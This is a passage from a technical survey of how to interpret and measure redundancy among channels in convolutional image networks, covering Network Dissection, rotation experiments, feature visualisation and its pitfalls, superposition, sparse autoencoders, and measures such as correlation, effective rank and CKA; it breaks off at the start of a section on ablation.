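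Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original study, observe that channels that detect the same object respond to visually different examples of it, even within a single network. These channels can also differ in how well they fit the label. Bau and colleagues show two house channels from the scene-trained ResNet-152, one scoring 0.142 and the other 0.087.

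Labels can also exaggerate differences. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, trained it further on Places, and relabelled the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer. The label changed for 117 channels, but all but eight of these still had something visual in common with what they detected before, most often a similar shape or texture. One channel went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, but a filter may respond similarly to patches of white fur and white water.

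During ordinary training, the number of concepts a layer detects can grow much faster than the number of channels that detect them. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the detectors in AlexNet's last convolutional layer early in training, when ten channels matched "grass" and at least nine matched "sky" or came close to it. Late in training, according to MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, 99 channels matched 61 concepts. Only five matched "grass", and one of the early grass channels had become one of six tree channels. The layer gained 11 detectors while the number of concepts more than doubled, which suggests that training makes channels specialise rather than adding copies of whatever they learned first.

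Making a layer wider has a more limited effect. When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and simplified the layers after it, many more concepts appeared, and accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, did not add a significant number of new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that further concepts may not help it classify scenes. The additional channels could also be making distinctions that Broden has no labels for. The plateau would be evidence of redundancy only if they are not, and counting labels can't show whether they are.

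The number of channels also affects comparisons between networks. ResNet-152 has the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG has the most per channel. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 channels of a VGG-16 layer. It used a revised method with more concepts and a looser activation threshold, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table above.

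### Whether a labelled channel is really a detector

Even if a channel's strongest 0.5% or 1% of activations match a concept well, its weaker activations may not. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of how selective AlexNet's channels are. Even the most selective channels missed many examples of their supposed object, responded to many other things, or both. The same was true of channels in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had called object detectors. The paper concludes that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

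By contrast, Bau and colleagues labelled channel 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 "airplane" in their 2020 study, although the network had been trained to classify scenes, without any aeroplane labels. They tested the channel on ImageNet, whose images and classes were not used in training, and classified an image as an aeroplane if the channel's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and the accuracy on everything else.

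Both sides can be right, because a channel can carry clear information about aeroplanes and still be unreliable for finding them on its own. Suppose the channel is wrong on 14.4% of aeroplanes and 14.4% of other images. ImageNet has two aeroplane classes out of 1,000, so a set with one image per class would yield about 1.7 correct detections and 144 false alarms. For the question of redundancy, it is enough that a "detector" carries information about its class, since two channels can carry different information without either being reliable by itself.

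### Rotating the channels

Researchers who label individual channels assume that channels are the right units to label. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, which give 256 numbers at each position in the image. A random weighted sum of those numbers is also a signal that one could try to label. Earlier researchers had reported that such random sums were as meaningful as individual channels. If so, one would learn little specific to a channel from its label.

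Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer. With only two channels, $a$ and $b$, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with

$$r_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Replacing channels $a$ and $b$ with $r_1 = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $r_2 = (a - b)/\sqrt{2}$ loses no information, because $a = (r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$. But if $a$ detects lamps and $b$ detects stairs, $r_1$ responds to both and $r_2$ to the difference between them. The same can be done to the full layer. The network can be written as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ computes the 256 channels and $g$ does everything after them. A random rotation $Q$ turns the channels into $Qf(x)$, and a modified second half, $g'(r) = g(Q^\top r)$, undoes the rotation, so the network's outputs are exactly the same.

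The full rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew as the rotation approached the full one. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on Places and another trained on ImageNet, and the number dropped substantially in both. The Places network lost more concepts, but it also started with more.

They also checked that a network could learn from the rotated channels without the reverse rotation. They froze the convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the layers after them. Accuracy on Places rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

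After rotation, most channels that match a concept match a texture. MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers the preceding layer of AlexNet after a full rotation. Of its 49 labelled channels, 41 match textures, including 22 that match the single texture "grid", and only seven match an object.

So individual channels are much more likely than random mixtures of channels to match concepts people have words for. A plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives individual channels a role in training that arbitrary mixtures don't have.

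This is evidence that channels have meanings of their own, but it is weaker evidence about redundancy, because a rotation preserves the number of linearly independent directions in a layer. If 256 channels contain only 100 independent signals, they still contain 100 after rotation. The count of concepts can therefore fall by 80% while linear redundancy stays the same. The result is also compatible with the finding by Nanda's group that a random fifth of a layer can be enough to sort simple photographs. Each channel may tend to respond to its own concept while many different groups of channels carry enough information for an easy task.

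When Bau's group added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts its channels detected dropped significantly, although accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that evening out the scale of the channels lets the network learn rotated versions of its features during training. ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation throughout and still has the most concepts of any network they tested, so batch normalisation doesn't by itself prevent a network from detecting many concepts.

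### Can people predict what a channel will do?

If a picture explains a channel, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the channel will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied reference images for a channel and then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. Some saw optimised pictures, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and others saw photographs that strongly activate the channel.

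People who saw the optimised pictures chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With photographs they reached 92%, and were faster and more confident. With only one reference image, the scores fell to 65% for an optimised picture and 73% for a photograph. Photographs worked better than optimised pictures in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for both randomly chosen and hand-picked channels.

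That result is awkward for feature visualisation, since Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. A defender can point out that the task favours photographs, because the new images are photographs too and a participant can succeed by matching whatever tends to appear alongside the feature. For instance, a participant who mistook the curve detector for a clock detector would rarely choose the wrong image, so optimised images gain no advantage in this task from distinguishing the two. Still, for predicting which photographs will activate a channel, the experiment clearly favours looking at other photographs over optimised images.

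The 82% figure includes randomly chosen channels, so the galleries of interpretable channels are not wholly a product of careful selection. However, the task compares extreme activations, and most of a channel's activations are weak or moderate.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the same sort of experiment on nine networks and found no gain in interpretability from larger models or larger training sets. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the latest generation seemed to be harder. This doesn't imply that newer networks have more redundant channels, because the test measures how clear each channel is, whether or not it duplicates another. A layer of 2,000 distinct channels would still score badly if they were hard to interpret.

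### How a visualisation can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested how misleading optimised pictures can be. They altered networks so that a channel's visualisation showed a picture they had chosen, while the channel still behaved normally on real photographs.

The trick relies on the fact that images produced during optimisation look unlike photographs, so a network can learn to tell them apart. Let $d(x)$ be 0 for a photograph and 1 for an artificial image, let $a(x)$ be the channel's ordinary response and $b(x)$ a response to some unrelated pattern, both zero or above, and let $M$ be a number larger than either can reach. In simplified form, the altered channel computes

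$$u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a(x) - M\,d(x)\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b(x) - M\,(1-d(x))\big)$$

For a photograph, the second term is zero and the channel returns $a(x)$. Feature visualisation starts from noise, where $d(x) = 1$, so the first term is zero and the search moves towards an input that maximises $b$. The resulting picture therefore doesn't show anything about how the channel responds to photographs.

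Ordinary networks have no such switch, and a defender can fairly object that a rigged example proves only that deception is possible. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also studied networks they had not altered. They found that even when an optimised picture and a photograph both strongly activate the same unit near the end of the network, they produce very different patterns of activation in the layers before it. We therefore can't assume that a channel reached its high value for the same reasons in both cases. This doesn't show that the optimised pictures are wrong. An image made only of repeated fur should produce unusual activations in early layers, but it may still correctly indicate that a channel responds to fur.

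Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general theoretical argument. A visualisation shows where a function is highest, and perhaps where it is lowest, but the viewer has to guess the rest. For example, if an input runs from 0 to 1, the channels $x$ and $x^{10}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualisations are identical. Yet at $x = 0.5$, the first responds with 0.5 and the second with about 0.001. The two extremes would determine every value in between if the viewer knew in advance that the channel was a straight-line function, but they determine almost nothing if it could be any function a neural network can compute. Geirhos and colleagues prove that visualisations are a reliable guide only for a very small set of functions, which excludes neural networks in general. They suggest designing networks with more restricted structure to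 make visualisations reliable.

The proof concerns what visualisations can guarantee by themselves, whereas *Feature Visualization* presents them as one tool to combine with others. The case for curve detectors also rests on drawn curves, hand-labelled photographs and the weights, none of which depend on the visualisations being accurate. The criticism is more serious for the thousands of channels for which the only evidence is a visualisation, or a visualisation and a few photographs. It also matters for redundancy because two channels might behave differently on nearly every photograph despite having identical visualisations, or almost identically despite having different ones.

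### Polysemantic channels and superposition

Network Dissection gives each channel one label, but some channels respond to several things. GoogLeNet has a channel that responds to both horses and dogs, and another, labelled "airplane", that responds to jets and to white ellipsoids. The things in each pair look somewhat alike, but Olah's group found a channel in GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such polysemantic channels is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels.

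Two channels can handle three features if the features rarely occur together. Suppose channel 1 responds to fur with strength 1 and to leaves with strength 0.7, while channel 2 responds to wheels with strength 1 and to leaves with strength 0.7. Fur then gives the pair of activations (1, 0), wheels give (0, 1) and leaves give (0.7, 0.7). The next layer can separate all three:

$$\text{fur} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{wheels} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad \text{leaves} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

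The drawback is that features are confused when they occur together. A furry dog beside a wheel gives (1, 1), so the next layer detects leaves but neither the dog nor the wheel.

Suppose a layer has two channels. Channel 1 responds strongly to fur, channel 2 responds strongly to wheels, and both respond weakly to leaves. The photographs that most strongly activate each channel would show only fur or only wheels, so someone comparing them would wrongly conclude that the channels have nothing in common. The shared response to leaves does not make either channel redundant, however. Without channel 2, the network could not detect wheels, and it could not distinguish leaves from faint fur because each activates channel 1 weakly.

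Some channels in InceptionV1 seem to respond to more than one feature. Olah's group traced a fairly clean car detector in one layer and found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. They suggest that the two features share channels because this requires fewer of them, which works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

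If features are combinations of channels, one needs a way to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder learns to do this. It takes the list $x$ of a layer's activations at one position, converts it to a longer list $h$ of feature activations, and tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activation. In the example above, the autoencoder could represent the leaf activations (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of fur plus 0.7 of wheels, with a total feature activation of 1.4. A separate leaf feature that points along (0.7, 0.7) needs an activation of only 1, so the penalty favours the separate feature.

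Gorton applied autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. The extra curve detectors they found were the clearest result, because the curve family was already understood well enough for Gorton to tell which detectors had been missing. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic channels into simpler features.

This is compatible with the rotation test, which found that channels align better with concepts than random mixtures of channels do. A few thousand particular mixtures can be meaningful even if almost all random ones are meaningless, and a sparse autoencoder searches for the meaningful ones.

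The later layers have received less attention. InceptionV1 sends its input through parallel branches with different filter sizes and joins their outputs. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines whether related features gather in the same branch. It uses a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the others to zero, which controls sparsity directly. The paper gives examples of related features concentrated in one branch, and of features spread over more than one layer, which it calls cross-layer superposition. If such superposition is common, even a complete analysis of one layer's channels would miss some of what the network represents. The evidence so far consists of examples, and the paper calls for automated methods to survey the whole network.

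Sparse autoencoders do not give a count of distinct features either. The experimenter chooses the length of $h$, and a longer $h$ can split one broad feature into several narrow ones, just as a larger vocabulary would split "dog" into breeds.

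## Measures of channel diversity and what each one misses

Researchers can also calculate how varied a layer's channels are directly from its weights or activations, without a list of concepts or human judges. They use several measures from statistics and linear algebra, which often disagree because they respond to different kinds of overlap.

A layer with three channels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows how the measures differ. Each channel has a variance of 1, $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $c$ is independent of both. Intuitively, the layer holds a little more than two channels' worth of signal, since $b$ adds only a little to $a$.

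### Cosine similarity of filters

The cheapest measure needs only the weights. If $w_i$ is the list of all the weights in filter $i$, the cosine similarity of two filters is

$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two filters is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if they are perpendicular (like the vertical and horizontal edge filters described earlier) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

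If two channels' filters have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, one channel can be unnecessary, because the next layer can get the same total by changing its weight on the other. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) shows this for fully connected ReLU networks. With batch normalisation, this is no longer guaranteed, because each channel has its own learned shift. For example, two identical filters with shifts of 1 and −1 give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and neither is a multiple of the other.

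At lower values, the cosine doesn't reliably show how similarly channels behave, because their outputs also depend on the inputs. Suppose each channel in the example copies a different one of three inputs, so the filters are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the first two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbouring pixels might, then so do the outputs of $a$ and $b$, yet all three cosines are 0. The cosine can also overstate similarity. The filters (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the first input is always zero, their outputs are exact opposites.

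Filter weights also don't show how the next layer uses a channel, so *CUP* (2019) groups filters by both their incoming and outgoing weights.

Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, used cosine similarity to count redundant filters in trained networks. Their method starts with each filter in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters while the average cosine between their filters exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One filter represents each final cluster, and the rest count as redundant. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) had already applied this method to pruning.

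In fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, the number of redundant features grew almost in proportion to width, and it also grew with depth. With 100 units per layer, a network with one hidden layer had no pair of features with a cosine similarity above 0.4, while one with four hidden layers had many pairs at around 0.9. Sigmoid, ELU and SELU networks learned more redundant features than tanh and ReLU networks, and their redundancy nearly always rose as layers were added.

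The convolutional networks were four versions of VGG trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of redundant filters at each threshold, averaged over layers.

| | VGG-11 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Redundant at τ = 0.4 | 34.0% | 37.8% | 58.8% | 72.4% |
| Redundant at τ = 0.5 | 24.1% | 26.9% | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Redundant at τ = 0.6 | 17.7% | 19.1% | 45.5% | 64.5% |
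| Redundant at τ = 0.7 | 12.8% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy on test images | 92.1% | 93.7% | 93.5% | 93.2% |

The deeper networks have more similar filters, but the layers that VGG-16 and VGG-19 add are among the wider ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of width. The choice of threshold also matters a lot, since VGG-11 is 34% redundant at one threshold and 13% at another.

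Ayinde and colleagues suggest that networks with more redundant filters may generalise worse. The results in the table offer little support for this. From VGG-13 to VGG-19, the share of filters that are redundant at the strictest threshold rises from 13% to 60%, but accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. VGG-11 has the fewest redundant filters and the lowest accuracy, and Ayinde and colleagues suspect this is because it is too small for the task.

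The filters in other convolutional networks are much less similar. In the later layers of ResNet-56, *Neuron Merging* (2020) found that the cosine between a filter and its nearest neighbour was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. These layers have 64 filters of 576 weights each, and with random weights, the nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.1. According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), RoyChowdhury and colleagues found similar weights far more often in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones, so results from fully connected networks may not carry over.

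### Correlation and overlap of activations

Correlation compares what two channels do on actual images. If $x_i$ is the list of channel $i$'s activations and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation, then

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_i,x_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

This gives 0.9 for $a$ and $b$, an overlap that the filter cosines did not show. It also indicates how much variance remains after averaging two channels, which is 95% for $a$ and $b$ but only 50% for $a$ and $c$.

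*Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) notes that the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers equals their correlation only after one subtracts each list's mean. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so skipping this step can make unrelated channels look alike. Two channels that both average 10 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.

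Centring matters in real networks too. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) mapped the deep channels of a ResNet-50 back to the input image. One shared component accounted for 95.9% of the total squared signal on average, but its share fell sharply after centring the channels.

The main weakness of pairwise correlation is that it misses dependence among several channels. Take 16 independent channels with a variance of 1 and add a seventeenth:

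$$s=\frac{x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{16}}{4}$$

Dividing by 4 gives $s$ a variance of 1 as well. Its correlation with each of the 16 channels is only 0.25, so a search for similar pairs would miss that together they determine $s$ completely.

Correlation also misses curved relationships. If $x$ is symmetric around zero, $x$ and $x^2$ have a correlation of 0 even though $x$ determines $x^2$. This matters less for pruning, because the next convolution can only form weighted sums of its inputs and could not rebuild $x^2$ from $x$.

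Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs*, used a measure of overlap that does not require a linear relationship between channels. For each image and channel, they found the other images whose maps in that channel were most similar. They dropped any neighbour that lay behind a closer one in roughly the same direction. Two channels overlap if an image has many of the same neighbours in both. A layer's score is the number of neighbours that pairs of channels share, divided by the average number of neighbours per channel.

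Bonet and colleagues applied this measure to small networks trained on CIFAR-10, with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each, using 1,000 training images. The overlap was considerable in the early layers and lowest in the last convolutional layer. The VGG results come from comparing the filters of whole networks of different depths, whereas Bonet and colleagues compared the activations of equally wide layers within one network, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

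They also varied dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random activations during training. More dropout meant less overlap in the intermediate layers. This is surprising because people often expect, as in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), that dropout will make a network store the same information in several places. Both the result and the expectation could be right if dropout spreads information across many channels without making any two of them alike, as in the example with 16 channels and their sum.

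Networks with more overlap between channels in the last convolutional layer had lower test error, so overlap is not necessarily wasteful. In the most accurate network, a few channels accounted for most of the overlap, while others were nearly independent. These results come from layers with 16 channels, and layers with hundreds may behave differently.

### Principal components and effective rank

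Principal component analysis looks at all the channels at once. It replaces them with uncorrelated mixtures, ordered by variance, and the variances are the eigenvalues of the channels' covariance matrix. In the three-channel example, the covariance matrix is also the correlation matrix:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0\\0.9&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance matrix of channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ has eigenvalues 1.9 for $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, 1.0 for $c$ and 0.1 for $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The first two components explain 2.9 of the total variance of 3, leaving 3.3% unexplained. Two components are enough if up to 5% may be left unexplained, but a 1% limit requires all three.

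Effective rank avoids the cut-off. It converts each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ into a share of the total, $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

It equals the number of channels if all eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if one direction holds all the variance. In the example, the shares are 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03, which gives about 2.2.

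That fits the intuitive answer, but other formulas for the same idea give different numbers. Smirnov, Kononov and colleagues (2026), in *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure*, discuss two relatives of effective rank. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 1.6 here. The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, or 1.9. They prove that, for a correlation matrix of $C$ channels, the participation ratio depends only on the average squared correlation between pairs, $\bar r^2$:

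$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{C}{1+(C-1)\,\bar r^2}$$

The three squared correlations in the example are 0.81, 0 and 0, which average 0.27, and 3/(1 + 2 × 0.27) is again 1.9. So the participation ratio of a correlation matrix adds no information to the pairwise correlations and has the same weakness.

*LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports two versions of the entropy formula. One standardises each channel and uses the squared singular values, which are proportional to the variances. The other, RankMe, uses the singular values themselves, without standardising or centring. Because RankMe doesn't square the singular values, directions with little variance count for more, and the example scores 2.6 instead of 2.2. A reported "effective rank" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

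Noise also raises effective rank. Smirnov and colleagues prove that adding equal, independent noise to every channel never lowers the effective rank. In the example, noise with a variance of 1 changes the eigenvalues to 2.9, 2.0 and 1.1 and raises the effective rank from 2.2 to 2.8, even though it makes the layer less informative.

Rotating a layer's channels doesn't change the effective rank of their covariance matrix. A layer with a clean detector in every channel therefore has the same effective rank as a random rotation of it, even though rotation destroyed most of the recognisable concepts in AlexNet. Effective rank describes the space that the channels span together, so it doesn't show which channels to remove.

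### The determinant and regression on the remaining channels

The determinant of the correlation matrix is 1 if all the channels are uncorrelated and 0 if any channel is an exact weighted sum of others. In the example it is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. One can build it up a channel at a time, because adding channel $j$ to a set $S$ multiplies the determinant by the share of $j$'s variance that the set can't explain:

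$$\det R_{S\cup\{j\}}=\det R_S\,(1-R^2_{j\mid S})$$

The value is 1 for $a$ alone, stays at 1 when $c$ is added, and falls to 0.19 when $b$ is added as well. The best pair is therefore $c$ with either $a$ or $b$. Shu uses the same calculation to choose which channels to keep when pruning.

The determinant is hard to interpret as a summary of a whole layer because it can be lower for a more diverse layer. A layer of 200 channels made of 100 separate pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9, has a determinant of about $10^{-72}$. A layer with 199 independent channels and one exact copy is much more diverse, but its determinant is 0.

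The quantity $R^2$ in that formula is itself a measure of redundancy, and it comes closest to the practical question of whether the remaining channels can replace the removed ones. If $X$ holds the activations of the removed channels, $Y$ those of the kept ones, and both are centred, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $B$ holds the best regression weights. Removing $b$ gives an $R^2$ of 0.81, because $0.9a$ predicts most of it. Removing $c$ gives 0.

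$R^2$ depends on which channels are removed, and the scores for removing single channels don't determine the score for removing several. Channels $a$ and $b$ each have an $R^2$ of 0.81 when predicted from the others, but removing both leaves only $c$, which predicts neither.

The measures give quite different pictures of the two example layers:

| Measure | Channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ | Sixteen channels and their scaled sum |
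|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation between two channels | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Components needed, 5% unexplained | 2 | 16 |
| Components needed, 1% unexplained | 3 | 16 |
| Effective rank | 2.2 | 15.7 |
| Determinant | 0.19 | 0 |
| Highest $R^2$ of one channel given the rest | 0.81 | 1 |

The 17-channel layer looks far more diverse than the other by pairwise correlation, but only it can lose a channel without losing information. This is obvious from its determinant and $R^2$ but barely visible in its effective rank, which is 15.7 out of 17.

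### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations recorded on the same images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers, and one can also use it to compare a full layer with the part that survives pruning. The usual linear version, for centred activations $X$ and $Y$, is

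$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

It is 1 if the two sets are identical up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if every channel in one set is uncorrelated with every channel in the other.

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to identify corresponding layers in different networks, and it does this well. They tested it on ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network, each trained from different random starting weights. Linear CKA correctly matched layers with their counterparts in other copies 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression.

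CKA is much less useful for detecting lost channels. In the three-channel example, CKA with the full layer is 0.92 after dropping $b$ and 0.89 after dropping $c$. The scores are almost the same, although dropping $b$ loses a fifth of one channel's variance and dropping $c$ loses a whole independent signal. Keeping only $a$ still gives 0.84.

CKA weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that a component's influence grows with the square of its variance, so one with ten times the variance has a hundred times the influence.

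Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured the consequences in BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, until the CKA distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two copies trained from different random starts. By then they had deleted 97% of the components, and the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. An older measure, the Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, exceeded its own threshold after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when the probe's accuracy was still 70%.

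*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on the first and last layers of ResNet-18, which, unlike BERT, is a convolutional network. The average threshold for CKA was 99%.

CKA can also be too sensitive. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested it on artificial data with a few large components and many small ones. Removing only the largest lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicate channels also distort CKA. If one layer has two independent channels and another has nine copies of the first and one of the second, the layers carry the same information, but their CKA is only 0.78.

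CKA matches layers across networks well, arguably because the large components it emphasizes are the ones networks reliably share. This makes it useful for comparing networks, but a high CKA between a full layer and a pruned one does not prove that pruning lost nothing important.

### Scale, images and positions

Channel scale is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network. Multiplying channel $c$ by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on it by 10 doesn't change the network's output. But it raises the variance of $c$ to 100, reduces the effective rank of the covariance matrix from 2.2 to 1.1, and makes a single component explain 98% of the variance. If both $a$ and $b$ were then deleted, the CKA between the full and reduced sets of channels would be 0.9998.

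Standardising every channel first, as the correlation matrix does, solves this problem. But a channel that almost never activates, and whose few activations are mostly noise, then counts as much as the most active channel in the layer.

Measures that use activations also depend on the images. If the images were all photographs of dogs, a wheel detector would hardly respond, so it would look useless. Smirnov and colleagues use this dependence to score images. They calculate effective rank across the positions of a single image, averaged over four layers of ResNet-18, and the result correlates at 0.72 with people's ratings of the image's complexity.

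The amount of data limits what these measures can detect. A 7×7 map has 49 positions, so after each channel's mean is subtracted, one image can't show more than 48 independent directions among the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last stage. With too few images, regression can also make a channel look redundant when it isn't. Given 1,000 images and 2,047 kept channels in the penultimate layer, it can usually fit the remaining channel perfectly even if that channel is pure noise. A high $R^2$ is therefore convincing only if it holds on held-out images.

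*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilized with 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that gives more weight to small differences between similar images needed 30,000.

Shu treats every position in a channel's map as a separate observation, while other researchers first average each map to one number. Suppose two channels have maps of (2, 0) and (0, 2) on one image, and (4, 0) and (0, 4) on another. Both channels average 1 on the first image and 2 on the second, so their averages are perfectly correlated. Treating positions separately gives a correlation of −0.82, because the channels are never active in the same place.

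Averaging each channel over all positions hides differences in location, which matter in the middle of a network but not after the final averaging step in ResNet-50. Comparing channels position by position can make a copy shifted by one pixel look like a different channel, even though the next layer's 3×3 filters could partly undo the shift.

### Low-variance channels can still matter

Principal components, effective rank and CKA all give more weight to directions with more variance, but a direction with little variance can still be important. A channel that equals 1 on images of one ImageNet class and 0 on the other 999 has a variance of about 0.001. In a layer with a hundred other channels of variance 1, it accounts for 0.001% of the total, so any ordinary variance cutoff would discard it. If nothing else in the layer identifies that class, the network could no longer recognize the class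 without this channel.

There is some evidence that low-variance directions matter in practice. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained simple classifiers on the principal components of a network's layers. Most of the variance was unnecessary for classification, but one type of classifier, a support vector machine, also drew useful information from the low-variance components. The paper therefore criticises the common practice of keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance. The diffused redundancy score from Nanda's group avoids this problem by measuring a probe's accuracy instead of variance, but its result depends on the task.

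None of the activation measures accounts for how strongly the next layer uses a channel. Suppose the next layer gives $b$ a weight of 10 and $c$ a weight of 0.1. Replacing $b$ with its best prediction, $0.9a$, leaves an output error with variance $10^2\times0.19=19$. Deleting $c$ leaves an error with variance $0.1^2\times1=0.01$. Replacing $b$ therefore causes 1,900 times as much error variance as deleting $c$, even though $b$ is the more replaceable channel by $R^2$.

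Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested whether this combination of unexplained variance and outgoing weights predicts which removed channel would help most if restored. The tests covered ten places in ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. Unexplained variance alone was not enough to rank the channels. When Shu included the next layer's weights, the predicted ranking closely matched the measured one, with rank correlations between 0.865 and 1.000 on 4,096 ImageNet images. These results are for restoring one channel at one layer, and Shu found that they do not by themselves explain what happens when pruning affects many layers at once.

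## Removing one channel at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a network depends on a channel is to switch it off and count the mistakes. This test, called ablation, accounts for the effect of later layers' weights, which most measures of diversity leave out. It can also test the labels researchers give channels. If a channel detects beds and the network uses it, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms.

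### Class-selective channels and overall accuracy

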